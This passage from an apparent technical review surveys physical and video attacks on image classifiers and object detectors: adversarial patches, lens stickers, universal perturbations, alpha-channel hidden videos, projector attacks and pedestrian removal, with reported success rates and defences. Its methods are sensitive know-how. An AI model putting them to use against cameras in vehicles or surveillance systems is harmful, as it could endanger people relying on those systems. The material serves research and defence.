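4. It pastes this region onto a set of clean photographs and counts how many of them become "toaster". A large region might change labels simply by covering things up, so the program repeats the test with a meaningless pattern in the same place and records the model's confidence.
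5. It compares both results with those for ordinary images. If the region changes many labels but the meaningless pattern hardly lowers the model's confidence, SentiNet reports an attack.

On the banana video, SentiNet detected the patch in 93.7% of the frames that contained it and left VGG16's correct label in place in 90.2% of the frames without it. It missed the patch in about 34 frames and raised a false alarm in about 60. Chou and colleagues also considered a system that gives one answer every 10 frames by majority vote over the preceding frames. This system labelled the whole clean video correctly and rejected the whole attacked video. Rejecting the video stops the false label "toaster" but doesn't by itself restore the correct label, "banana".

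The check was too slow for live use on their hardware. It took about 2.5 seconds, 2 of them spent dividing the frame into regions. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 75 more frames in that time.

### Misidentified or outcompeted?

Brown and colleagues explained their result by how classifiers are trained. A photograph may show several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network must learn to pick out the most salient item. A patch can be far more salient to the network than any real object. On this account, the network may still detect the banana but output a different label.

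The confidences from the tabletop test aren't enough to show whether this is right. Suppose a model with only two labels scores "banana" at 10.0 and "toaster" at 6.5, which gives "banana" about 97%. If the patch only raises "toaster" to 14.6, "toaster" gets 99%. If it only lowers "banana" to 1.9, "toaster" also gets 99%, because its lead is 4.6 in both cases. In a model with 1,000 labels, lowering the "banana" score alone would probably put some other label on top, so the "toaster" score probably rose, but the "banana" score may have fallen as well.

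The photograph of the real toaster gives the salience explanation some support. In the small trial with the published code, it made "toaster" the top label on only 1 of 16 images but put it in the top five on about 6. A real toaster evidently competes with the rest of the scene for the top label and usually ranks lower, while a patch of the same size usually ranks first. Pintor and colleagues found a similar pattern with weak patches: GoogLeNet ranked the target label first on only 9.0% of images but in the top five on 32.6%, so the patches added evidence for their label even when it didn't rank first.

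Other figures from the same study show that the patches must have raised several labels at once, lowered the correct one, or both. If a patch only raised its own label, the correct label would drop from first place to second at worst. ResNet-18 ranked the correct label first on 69.7% of clean images, so it should have ranked it in the top two on at least that many patched images. It ranked it in the top five on only 53.5%. SqueezeNet ranked the correct label first on 58.0% of clean images and in the top five on only 25.9% of patched ones. Some of this drop probably comes from the patch covering part of the object. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) moved one of these patches from random positions to positions over the object, and ResNet-50's error rate rose from 39% to 46%.

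There is also direct evidence that a patch need not be salient. *LaVAN* (2018) describes patches that covered 2% of the image, stayed off the main object and still produced whatever label the attacker chose. When the researchers used gradients to find which pixels to change to undo the error, the patch often did not stand out from the rest of the image. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) describes patches, each covering about 8% of the image, that were trained both to produce the wrong label and to keep Grad-CAM's heatmap from highlighting them.

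This conflicts with a claim by Chou and colleagues, who tested attackers with full knowledge of SentiNet. They concluded that a patch could escape detection only by becoming so inconspicuous to the network that it no longer worked on most images. *Fooling Network Interpretation* reports high success for universal patches that largely avoided the heatmap, but on a data set with only 20 labels, which may make the task easier. It seems safest not to treat a heatmap as a measurement of what decided the label. SentiNet's results show that an ordinary toaster patch lights up under Grad-CAM, but an attacker can apparently train a patch that mostly doesn't.

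The network's design affects whether a patch can alter the features computed from the banana or only outweigh them. In some networks, each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image. *PatchGuard* (2020) points out that a patch can then corrupt only a few features, so it must give those few abnormally high values to change the label. The features computed from the banana stay the same, and the patch can only outweigh them. In an ordinary deep network, a feature near the output can depend on most of the image, including both the banana and the patch, so the patch may also change what the network computes at the banana's position.

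### A patch that removes other objects

An object detector offers a cleaner test because it doesn't have to choose one label for the whole image. Brown and colleagues predicted that a detector would label a toaster patch as a toaster and that the patch would not affect the rest of the image. If a patch works only because a classifier must choose a single label, a detector should still detect a banana elsewhere in the picture.

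Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, built a patch that makes a detector's boxes around other objects disappear. They attacked YOLOv3, which divides an image into a grid and has each cell propose boxes for objects, each with a confidence and label. They maximised the detector's error on all the real objects in the image, whereas Brown's team had maximised the confidence in one chosen label. They averaged this error over many images and over random changes in the patch's position, size, angle and brightness, and kept its colours within the valid range. The patch measured 80 to 120 pixels a side in a 416-by-416-pixel image, or roughly 4% to 8% of the area.

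They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones. At the confidence threshold normally used for live detection, the patch cut the score from 40.9 to 7.2. At a very low threshold, which includes even low-confidence detections, the score fell from 55.4 to 13.8. Because the patch was placed at random, it sometimes covered an object, but it was too small to hide most of them.

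Lee and Kolter then printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam with YOLOv3 running live. Boxes around other objects vanished although the patch didn't touch them, and even moving objects went undetected as long as the patch stayed still. The effect weakened with distance. When the patch was off to one side, it had to be larger to suppress distant objects, and it couldn't suppress detections made with high enough confidence. They showed examples but gave no success rate for the webcam.

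An object across the room occupies different grid cells from the patch, and the detector labels the two separately. The patch must therefore have suppressed the object's detection by changing what the detector computed at the object's position, even though the two didn't overlap.

Lee and Kolter's result doesn't quite refute Brown and colleagues' prediction, which concerned a patch trained to look like a toaster. Lee and Kolter also tested DPatch, an earlier patch trained to make a detector report it as the only object. The detector often found DPatch with high confidence but still found everything else. With valid colours, DPatch lowered the mAP only from 40.9 to 26.8 at the live threshold, little more than a random image did. The prediction therefore roughly holds for a patch trained to attract one label, but not for one trained to suppress objects.

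Lee and Kolter thought that the original attack relied partly on placing a high-confidence "deep net toaster" in the picture, and this probably explains most of the result in the tabletop photograph. A detector might well have reported both a banana and a toaster there. But the fall in the correct label's rank suggests that patches usually also weaken the evidence for the real object, so the strong toaster signal is unlikely to be the full explanation. Comparing the raw "banana" score with and without the sticker would show how much each effect contributed in that photograph.

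### Newer classifiers

All five of Brown's models are convolutional networks, which analyse an image by applying small filters to neighbouring pixels. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square tiles and compute relations between tiles, even distant ones. Kumar and Agarwal (*The Unseen Adversaries*, 2026) tested Pintor and colleagues' ten patches on both kinds. Of the five networks in the table, only ResNet-18 is one that Pintor's team used to train the patches. The last column gives the range over three kinds of added noise.

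| Classifier | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, patch | Target label, patch | Target label, patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.08% | 29.78% | 46.11% | 77.20–78.31% |
| VGG-16 | 78.30% | 46.45% | 11.74% | 38.88–39.60% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.70% | 60.85% | 7.04% | 27.72–30.34% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 85.10% | 82.68% | 0.71% | 4.14–5.70% |
| Swin-Tiny (transformer) | 85.74% | 83.71% | 0.67% | 8.68–10.75% |

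Without noise, the patches almost never made the transformers output the target label and barely reduced their accuracy. Noise made the patches several times more effective on the networks they had not been trained on. Random noise should not favour the attacker's label, so it plausibly weakens the evidence for the real object, which makes the patch more likely to determine the output. That could help an attacker in dim light, when a small camera produces noisy frames, although Kumar and Agarwal added their noise digitally.

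Transformers can be fooled by patches, although they resist these ones, which other researchers had computed on small convolutional networks. *IAP* (2025), which uses Brown's method as a baseline, reports a success rate of 97.9% when the attack targets Swin-Tiny itself, compared with 99.1% for VGG16 and 99.8% for ResNet-50. In *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a defence for transformers raises ViT-B/16's accuracy under Brown's attack by 75.0 points to 77.9%, so the undefended network was right only about 3% of the time. The patches in that study were 40 to 50 pixels square, no larger than Pintor's.

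*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, reaches a similar view of the wider literature. Early claims that transformers were more robust often rested on comparisons between large, heavily trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks. The difference that has held up is that attacks made for one kind of network do not easily transfer to the other. Attacks can transfer poorly even between networks built for the same job. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a patch made for one network that labels every pixel of a street scene lowered that network's score from 0.90 to 0.79 but had almost no effect on the others.

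An attacker can make a patch more likely to work by adapting it to the target model. *Vision Transformers* (2025) took a patch technique developed for convolutional detectors and adapted it to transformers that decide whether an image contains a person. The patches made the transformers miss the person between 40.04% and 99.97% of the time, depending on how each had been pre-trained. The rate was 65.17% for one based on DINOv3, a recent model. These tests were digital, and the researchers left a comparison with random patches for later, so some of the misses may have happened only because the patch covered part of the person.

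Printed patches may also be harder to use against transformers. In the 2021 study of single-image patches, a patch could lose much of its effect when it no longer lined up with the network's tiles. Someone who puts a sticker on a table can't control that alignment, but training the patch at random positions, as Brown and colleagues did, should make it less sensitive to misalignment.

There is less evidence about ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. Kimhi and colleagues plan to add it and a vision transformer to a later release of their benchmark. Patches from older networks might fool ConvNeXt more easily than ViT-B/16 because it is convolutional. But ResNet-50 is convolutional too, and without noise those patches made it output their target label only 7% of the time.

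## One pattern for every frame: stickers on the lens and changes to the video data, from 2018

A patch on a table changes size, angle and position in the picture whenever the camera moves, so Brown and colleagues had to train theirs over many placements. A pattern on the lens, or one that the attacker adds to the video data, stays in the same place in every frame, so the attacker only has to plan for what the camera will be pointing at.

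### Why a live feed favours a universal perturbation

An ordinary adversarial perturbation is made for one image that the attacker already has. On a live feed, the image doesn't exist until the camera captures it, and at 30 frames per second the next one arrives 33 milliseconds later. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018), Li, Song and colleagues therefore did the slow computation beforehand and only added the finished pattern to the stream. The pattern had to be universal because it had to work on frames that hadn't been captured yet.

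Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, had already shown that such patterns can cover the whole image and still be almost invisible. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines them by two conditions on the pattern v:

size of v ≤ ξ

P(label of x + v ≠ label of x) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from the images of interest

Attackers commonly measure a pattern's size as the largest change it makes to any colour value, or as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under the first measure, if ξ is 10 and δ is 0.2, the pattern may not change any colour value by more than 10 brightness steps, and it must change the label on at least 80% of images.

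These conditions describe an untargeted attack. For a targeted one, the attacker chooses a label y and solves this problem:

maximise E[log P(y | x + v)] for x drawn from X, with no value in v more than ξ from zero

This is the toaster patch's objective, except that the attacker adds the pattern to the whole frame instead of pasting it over one region, and the limit ξ keeps the pattern faint.

One faint pattern can work on most images, which is surprising because the gradient differs from image to image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the boundaries between a classifier's labels are geometrically related around different images, so a step in one direction can cross many of them. In terms of the linear account, the gradients for different images partly align, and a pattern that follows their shared direction shifts the scores on all of them. The patterns also transferred well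 to other networks. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), about 2,000 training images are enough to make a pattern that fools a network on at least half of all images.

### Dots on the lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed a few small coloured dots on transparent film and fixed the film over a camera lens. They called it the first universal physical perturbation they knew of, which seems too strong, since the toaster patch already worked in many scenes without recomputation. The new part was placing the pattern between the object and the sensor, where it affects everything in view without any change to the objects themselves.

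A dot on the lens is too close to be in focus. It blocks a little of the light headed for a wide area of the sensor, so even an opaque dot appears in the picture as a translucent blur. Below a certain size, shrinking the printed dot makes the blur more transparent but no smaller. The attacker therefore can't reproduce the fine, pixel-by-pixel patterns that most digital attacks use.

Li, Schmidt and Kolter modelled the blur by alpha blending, which mixes two colours in a proportion α:

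new pixel = (1 − α) × original pixel + α × dot colour

α = α_max × exp(−(s²/r²)^β)

Here s is the distance from the centre of the blur, r is its radius, α_max is its opacity at the centre, and β controls how sharply the edge fades. In one of the paper's illustrations, α_max is 0.3, r is 40 pixels and β is 1. The dot's colour then makes up 30% of the pixel at the centre, 11% of a pixel 40 pixels away and less than 1% of one 80 pixels away.

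Most settings of these numbers describe dots that no printer could make, so the researchers measured real dots before they looked for an attack. With the camera fixed in place, they photographed a scene with and without one printed dot. They then added a simulated dot to the clean photograph and adjusted it until the two images matched as closely as possible by structural similarity (SSIM), a standard score for how alike two images are. They repeated this with 50 dots to get one realistic setting for radius, opacity and fading. They also printed 50 colours and fitted a linear conversion from the colour sent to the printer to the colour the camera recorded. They then had to choose only each dot's position and which of ten colours it had.

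To choose them, they used a white-box search on ResNet-50. A grid of 45 × 45 positions and ten colours gives 20,250 options for each dot. Their program tried every option for one dot, kept the best, went on to the next dot, and cycled through the dots until the result stopped improving. It then fine-tuned the positions with gradients. For an attack that turns keyboards into mice, it scored each option by this average over photographs of keyboards:

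E[loss for "keyboard" − loss for "mouse"]

If the loss is the usual one, minus the logarithm of the confidence, this equals the average of log P(mouse) − log P(keyboard). By the softmax formula, that difference is the "mouse" score minus the "keyboard" score, which the attacker also had to change in the banana example. Six dots give the attacker only twelve coordinates and six choices of colour to adjust, while a digital perturbation of the same image has 150,528 adjustable values.

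The attack was correspondingly weaker. With six simulated dots, ResNet-50 labelled 36% of ImageNet's test photographs of keyboards "mouse" and 34% of those of street signs "guitar pick". Without the dots, both figures were 0%. The average across 50 randomly chosen pairs of labels was 31%. The 49.6% given in the abstract comes from ten simulated dots on photographs of keyboards, but the researchers used only six on the real stickers to keep them inconspicuous. When they dropped the requirement that the dots be faint and printable, one pattern made ResNet-50 label 83% of the street sign photographs "projector", so the physical limits evidently weakened the attack a great deal.

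For the physical test, they filmed objects through the stickers from various angles and distances and classified 1,000 frames for each sticker.

| Object and target label | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard as "mouse" | 548 | 181 | 271 |
| Keyboard as "space bar" | 522 | 158 | 320 |
| Street sign as "guitar pick" | 605 | 201 | 194 |
| Street sign as "envelope" | 525 | 253 | 222 |
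| Coffee mug as "candle" | 427 | 243 | 330 |

The attack succeeds on about 53% of frames on average, well above the rate for six simulated dots on photographs. That may be because each video shows a single object, while the photographs show many different keyboards and signs. Labeling a keyboard "space bar" is also a mild error, since the space bar is part of the keyboard.

More seriously, the researchers gave no counts for the same objects filmed without a sticker. ResNet-50 mislabels 36% of clean street-sign photographs, so some of the frames with "another wrong label" may be ordinary mistakes. The frames with the target label are better evidence that the sticker worked, because ordinary mistakes hardly ever produce the label "mouse" or "guitar pick".

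An attacker has to touch the camera to apply a sticker, but the spots it leaves in the picture look much like dust. The sticker also stays on until somebody removes it, a limitation that later attacks overcame by placing transparent displays in front of the lens.

Researchers have since used films on sensors other than cameras. In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented a "Perspective-Shift Attack" at VehicleSec, a conference on vehicle security. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) says the attacker puts a specific tape over a car's camera or its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Judging by the attack's name, the tape seems to change where objects appear to be rather than what they are identified as. The attack is relevant here mainly because a car could use LiDAR to check its camera's output, and somebody who can reach one sensor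 on the outside of a car can probably reach the other.

### The coffee mug and the ping-pong ball

The stickers were optimised on one kind of object, and nothing prevented them from affecting others. If the model labels everything in view "mouse", an operator will soon notice. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (*Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, 2021) tried to confine the error to one source class, so that the model would, for example, label ostriches "zebra" but still label jellyfish correctly. Their attack was white-box and used a digital pattern.

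At each step, their algorithm takes a batch of images, half from the source class and half from other classes. It computes one gradient that raises confidence in the target label for the source images, and another that raises confidence in the correct labels for the rest. Either gradient can be much larger than the other, so the algorithm rescales the second to match the first before combining them. It also keeps running averages of past gradients and takes smaller steps on pixels where the gradient varies a lot between batches. Finally, it trims the pattern back to the size limit.

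Akhtar and colleagues tested ten pairs of labels on each of four classifiers, with 50 unseen photographs per class. Under the per-value limit, no colour value could change by more than 15 brightness steps. Under the total limit, the square root of the sum of the squared changes could not exceed 4,500. For a 224×224 image, that allows a typical change of about 12 steps per value, with larger changes in places. Leakage is the share of images from other classes that also received the target label.

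| Classifier | Fooled, per-value limit | Leakage | Fooled, total limit | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.6% | 29.9% | 87.4% | 30.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 31.1% | 89.8% | 38.0% |
| Inception v3 | 71.0% | 24.1% | 70.8% | 45.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 86.4% | 37.1% | 90.2% | 56.0% |

The researchers describe this leakage as relatively low, but that is hard to accept for a live camera, because at 30%, nearly one in three other objects would also get the target label as the camera moved around a room. The method was far more selective on a face-recognition network, where it switched one person's identity to another's in 81.6% of images with only 1.9% leakage.

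They then added a single pattern to live phone video of a coffee mug, and VGG-16 labelled the mug "ping-pong ball" with high confidence. They report that this happened on every frame, although the imaging conditions varied. The published figure shows every 50th frame of one clip, and they don't give the total number of frames.

In this demonstration, software added the pattern to the video data after the camera had captured an ordinary mug. A person standing next to the phone would have found no sticker on the mug or the lens, and no screen or projector nearby. The demonstration is good evidence that one fixed pattern can keep working as the view changes, but not that the same pattern would still work after passing through a printer, a lens or a sensor.

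Akhtar and colleagues tested that separately by printing altered images and holding them in front of a webcam. They say the images were reasonably effective, even after slight rotations, but give no success rate.

A coffee mug was also one of the objects Li, Schmidt and Kolter tested with their lens sticker, and the classifier labeled it "candle" in 427 of 1,000 frames. The comparison is loose because the classifiers and target labels differ. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction, since the sticker could add only six blurry dots, while the digital pattern could adjust every pixel.

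### When the model looks at several frames together

The classifiers described so far process each frame separately. Li, Song and colleagues attacked C3D, a network that recognises human actions from clips of 16 consecutive frames. They assumed an attacker who knew the model and its training data and could alter the stream before it reached the classifier, but did not know at which frame each clip would begin.

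To find out how much that matters, they ran a standard iterative attack on the same frame at different positions in a clip and compared the resulting patterns. A correlation of 1 would mean that two patterns were identical up to scale. When the frame came fifth in one clip and ninth in the other, the average correlation was 0.39, and over all pairs of different positions it ranged from 0.17 to 0.47. The attack's success rate fell as the assumed start of the clip moved away from the real one, then recovered as the gap approached a full clip. Learning the real starting point would not solve the problem either. Video classifiers often use overlapping clips, so a frame can be ninth in one and fifth in the next, and a pattern computed for one position suits the other poorly. (Timing is a difficulty for attacks with flickering light too.)

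Their solution was a circular perturbation, a loop of 16 pattern frames trained to work from any starting point. They optimised the loop over every shift from 0 to 15 frames. This is the idea behind expectation over transformation, with a time delay as the transformation. They capped each change at 10 brightness steps.

They also had a stealth requirement like that of Akhtar and colleagues. In their example, a shoplifter wants one action to go unrecognised, but a pattern that disturbs every action might make ordinary customers look like shoplifters. They therefore trained the pattern to lower the correct score on the chosen action and preserve the correct scores on all others.

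The attack made C3D misclassify the chosen action more than 80% of the time, while C3D still recognised most of the others. This held for two collections of videos, one of everyday actions such as applying lipstick and one of hand gestures. The attack was untargeted and affected the recognition of actions, not objects.

The researchers also tried a simpler version, with the same pattern on all 16 frames. This removes the alignment problem, because shifting the loop in time doesn't change it. It worked well on some videos but not all. A single pattern is enough against a classifier that classifies each frame separately, as VGG-16 did with the mug, because there are no clip boundaries to align with.

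### What fits into 33 milliseconds

Adding a finished pattern to a 224×224 image takes 150,528 additions. At 30 frames per second, a phone can easily do the resulting 4.5 million or so additions per second. Computing a new pattern takes much longer.

*Adversarial Detection* (2022) describes an attack that computes its pattern during filming. It makes the object detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 report objects that aren't there, but doesn't change the labels of real ones. The attacker marks out an area of the picture, and the program repeatedly uses the detector's gradients to adjust a faint pattern there until the detector draws a box around a nonexistent object. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time within about 20 iterations, each taking 41 milliseconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

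*Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that removes pedestrians from video without using an adversarial perturbation. The program detects each pedestrian in a frame, finds the most recent earlier frame in which that part of the picture was empty, copies the empty background over the person and blends the edges. This requires a fixed camera, such as one mounted at a road junction, so that the background lines up. On an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, the mean time was 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame, depending on the detector and the resolution.

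| Computation | Time | Frames elapsed at 30 per second |
|---|---|---|
| One iteration of the false-box attack | 41 ms | 1.2 |
| Twenty iterations of the false-box attack | 780 ms | 23 |
| Removing pedestrians, fastest setting | 74 ms | 2.2 |
| Removing pedestrians, slowest setting | 172 ms | 5.2 |

Object removal therefore puts the feed about two to five frames behind. A program that processes one frame at a time also can't keep up with the camera. At 74 milliseconds per frame it finishes about 13 frames per second, and at 172 milliseconds fewer than 6, so it would have to drop more than half of the frames. Processing several frames in parallel could avoid this, but each frame would still come out late.

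Whether the delay matters depends on what the feed is for. Hasan and colleagues set a limit of 100 milliseconds for safety-critical vehicle applications, because a longer delay might itself reveal the attack. With a YOLO detector, the delay was about 74 and 97 milliseconds at the two resolutions, both within the limit. With the slower Faster R-CNN, it reached 172 milliseconds.

YOLO no longer detected any pedestrian in 94.48% of the attacked frames at the lower resolution. For Faster R-CNN, the rate was about 71% to 75%. These rates exclude frames for which the program found no earlier view of the empty background. The researchers took their 191 test frames two seconds apart, so they measured the speed on separate frames and did not show that the attack could keep up with a continuous feed.

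*Adversarial Detection* suggests spreading the work across frames. Neighbouring frames are so similar that the program can start from the pattern it made for the previous one. At 24 frames per second there is time for one iteration per frame, so a pattern that needs 20 iterations would be ready in a little under a second. After that, one iteration per frame might be enough to keep it working. However, the 90% success rate comes from still photographs, and the evidence for video is a demonstration.

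Computing the pattern live lets the attacker decide during filming where the false object should appear. This control adds little when the goal is to make the system misidentify a known object, because the pattern can be prepared before filming, as it was for the mug identified as a ping-pong ball.

### A second video in the alpha channel

An attacker who can replace the video file doesn't need to compute a perturbation or know anything about the model. Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, made files that show one video to people and another to the model. Some video formats store a fourth number for each pixel, called alpha, alongside red, green and blue. It records how opaque the pixel is. A video player blends the pixel with its own background:

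displayed colour = α × stored colour + (1 − α) × background colour

Many players use a black background, whose value is 0, so the displayed colour is α times the stored colour. Most vision models accept only red, green and blue. The software that prepares their input discards alpha, so the model receives the stored colour without the blending.

Suppose a pixel should have a brightness of 0.2 for people and 0.8 for the model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker stores 0.8 and sets α to 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The player displays 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the model receives 0.8. Since α cannot exceed 1, the visible video must never be brighter than the hidden one. Yi and colleagues ensured this by compressing the visible video's brightness to between 0 and 0.4 and the hidden video's to between 0.4 and 1. Both videos must be greyscale, because a single alpha value scales all three colours equally.

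They tested the method on driving videos with five object detectors. Every detector's boxes matched the hidden video better than the visible one, with an average overlap score of 44.1% against 8.2%. They also combined 6,660 pairs of action videos and gave the combined videos to Open-VCLIP, a model that matches videos to written labels. It ranked the hidden video's label first for 71.56% of them and the visible video's label first for 0.06%. In their examples from Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash, the model described the hidden scene.

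The paper reports a 100% success rate in all scenarios. That figure is fair for the detectors if success means a closer match to the hidden video, but 71.56% better measures how often a model output the label the attacker wanted.

The method is poorly suited to a live camera. Ordinary cameras don't record an alpha channel, and common formats such as MP4 discard it, so the attacker has to substitute a prepared file in a format that keeps it, such as WebM. It is more of a threat to systems that accept uploaded or stored video. As a simple defence, Yi and colleagues propose blending every frame with a black background, so that the model receives the same picture a person sees on an ordinary player.

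## Projected and flickering light that changes an object's label, from 2018

An attacker can use a projector to change how an object looks to a camera without a sticker or access to the video data, and can switch the pattern off or replace it in a fraction of a second. The attack is difficult because the projector and the object's surface both alter the pattern before it reaches the camera.

### What a projector can change

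Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, model the whole path from the projector to the photograph. For a matte surface and one colour channel, and leaving out the projector's blur, their model reduces to roughly this:

projected light E = G × p^γ

reflected light L = r × (A + E × cos θ)

recorded value = L^(1/γ′), cut off at 1

Here p is the value between 0 and 1 that the attacker sends to the projector for one pixel, and G is the projector's full brightness. The exponent γ (gamma) describes how steeply the light rises with p. The surface's reflectance, r, is the share of incoming light that it reflects, and θ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface. At 60 degrees, cos θ is 0.5, so the surface receives half as much projected light as it would head-on. A is the ambient light in the room. The camera's exponent, 1/γ′, brightens dark areas more than light ones.

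Suppose both gammas are 2.2, G is 1, the ambient light is 0.2 and the projector points straight at the surface. Raising a projector pixel from 123 to 148 on the 0-to-255 scale raises its light from 0.2 to 0.3, so the total light on the surface rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

| Surface | Reflected light before | Reflected light after | Change in linear light | Change in recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
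| Pale, reflectance 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.060 | 14 steps |
| Dark, reflectance 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 5 steps |

In linear light, the same projection changes the pale surface twelve times as much as the dark one. The camera's gamma reduces this ratio to about three, but it also amplifies sensor noise in dark areas, so the attacker's gain is smaller than it appears from the recorded values. Changing the dark surface by 0.06 would take 1.2 units of projected light, more than the projector's maximum of 1.

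The other basic limit is that a projector can only add light, as Nichols and Jasper (2018) point out in *Projecting Trouble*. With the projector off, the pale surface already reflects 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and no pattern can make it darker. Ambient light also dilutes the pattern. In the example, the extra 0.1 raises the total by 25%. If the room were ten times brighter, the same 0.1 would raise the total from 2.2 to 2.3, or less than 5%.

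Many later attacks partly avoid the first problem by lighting the whole scene with plain grey, so the pattern can darken a spot by removing some of that light. Their claims of stealth are based on comparing the attacked scene with the same scene under grey projector light. A person might therefore not notice the pattern but could easily notice that a projector is on.

### Trial and error with one bright square

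Nichols and Jasper pointed a projector and a web camera at objects in an office. They projected a black grid of 32×32 pixels with a single lit pixel, which appeared as a sizeable bright square on the scene. They chose the pixel's position and colour by differential evolution, a search that repeatedly combines candidates into new ones and keeps the better ones. The search needed no model of the projector or the room, because the program projected each candidate, photographed the result and classified the photograph.

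The classifier was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, which has only ten labels. For a printed picture of a horse, the classifier's confidence in "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. For a toy car, its confidence in "automobile" fell from 89% to 43%, and "truck" became the top label at 57%.

A second round of tests made these results look less impressive. Nichols and Jasper used one figurine for each of the ten labels and added two controls, plain white light and a randomly placed square. Light disrupted classification for six of the ten labels, but white light often worked about as well as the optimised square. For the aeroplane, mean confidence in the correct label fell from 1.00 to 0.15 under white light, 0.11 with a random square and 0.13 with the optimised one, so the search evidently added nothing in this case. The classifier also recognised the new horse and toy car under every kind of light,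 although the first round had successfully attacked both labels.

Searching with real projections is also slow. Each search in the second round took 200 photographs to set one square, and a detailed pattern has thousands of pixels. An attacker could instead measure a gradient by changing one projector value at a time, but a 256×256 colour pattern has 196,608 values. Han, Deng and Huang allow 200 milliseconds between projecting a pattern and photographing it, so a single gradient would take about 11 hours.

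### Modelling the projector and the surface

The alternative is to learn how the projector and the scene behave, and then optimise the pattern on a computer. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, did this with an explicit colour model. Their method, OPAD, describes each point of the scene by

g = V × M(f) + b

where f holds the red, green and blue values sent to the projector and g holds the values the camera records. M is the projector's response curve. V is a 3×3 matrix that gives the effect of each projected colour on each of the camera's colour channels, and b is the contribution of the background light. V and b differ from point to point because the object's surface does. Six calibration photographs are enough to estimate the model.

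Any standard attack can then run on top of it. At each step, the program computes an adversarial change to the photograph and the projector values that would produce it. It limits these values to what the projector can display, then calculates what the camera would record. Without this correction, the attack may require colours that no projected light could produce on that object.

The model also predicts which objects are hard to attack. Fabric and rough surfaces respond to all three projected colours, so the attacker can change their appearance over a wide range. The range is narrow for a shiny apple, which reflects the light away, and for a bright red shirt, whose red values are already near the camera's limit.

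The results fit this prediction. The researchers made 16 targeted attacks on each of four objects, one for each combination of four target labels, two limits on the perturbation and two classifiers. All 16 worked on a cardigan, 8 on a basketball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear, or 31 of 64 in total. On the cardigan, the target labels "buckler" (a small shield) and "whiskey jug" worked as often as the more closely related "poncho" and "wool", though with lower average confidence. The object's surface therefore seems to have mattered more than any resemblance between its original label and the target label.

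Correcting each point separately also made the attack succeed much more often. Gnanasambandam and colleagues tried to give a book 15 different wrong labels and succeeded with 10. An earlier method that applied one colour correction to the whole picture succeeded with 3.

They also took a 3,600-lumen projector outdoors and made a classifier label a real metal stop sign as a speed limit. In further tests on a metal stop sign, the attack still worked after a 30-degree change in the camera's position and moderate zooming, but failed when the camera zoomed out too far. It also worked when they changed the camera's sensitivity to light, up to the highest setting, where many pixels saturated. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't give a success rate. The researchers accept that the pattern remains visible, because it has to be strong enough to make up for losses in the projector and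 at the surface.

*SPAA* (Huang and Ling, 2020) had already taken a different approach, training a neural network to imitate the projector and camera together. One part of the network learns where each projected pixel lands in the photograph, and another learns how the scene changes that pixel's colour. The network also receives a mask of the areas the projector can reach, so the attack doesn't rely on light in shadowed areas. For each scene, the camera photographed 500 projected patterns in about three minutes, and training took another 6.5 minutes on three graphics cards.

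The attack starts from a plain grey pattern and takes 50 steps. Each step strengthens the attack if the simulated photograph doesn't yet produce the target label with 90% confidence, or if the change is still below a chosen size. Otherwise, the step makes the pattern less visible. The 90% threshold leaves a margin for errors in the simulation, because a pattern that only just succeeds on the computer will often fail on the real object.

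In Huang and Ling's tests on 13 scenes, the targeted success rate rose with the size of the change allowed, from 73% to 98% for ResNet-18, from 69% to 95% for VGG-16, and from 42% to 77% for Inception v3. Untargeted attacks worked on all 13 scenes, except for two scenes with Inception v3 at the smallest size. Huang and Ling also tried the search that Nichols and Jasper had used, with the lit spot enlarged to 41×41 pixels. It never produced the target label and caused some other error on only 8% to 23% of scenes. The simulation has to be part of the optimisation, because when they computed an ordinary digital attack first and looked for a matching projection afterwards, targeted success was only 20% to 41%. This was partly because the digital attack had put patterns in shadows that the projector could not reach.

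An attacker who only wants the model to be wrong may not need a detailed pattern. In *Adversarial Color Projection*, Hu, Shi and Tian (2022) lit the whole object with one colour. They chose its hue and intensity by particle swarm optimisation, in which each candidate moves towards the best solution it has found and the best the group has found. The search uses the model's confidence but not its gradients, so the attack is black-box. Their untargeted attack succeeded in 100% of indoor tests and 82.14% of outdoor ones. Together with the white-light results from 2018, this suggests that unusual lighting alone often disturbs a classifier, and that detailed patterns are needed mainly to choose which wrong label the model gives or to keep the change faint.

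### Several classifiers and a moving camera

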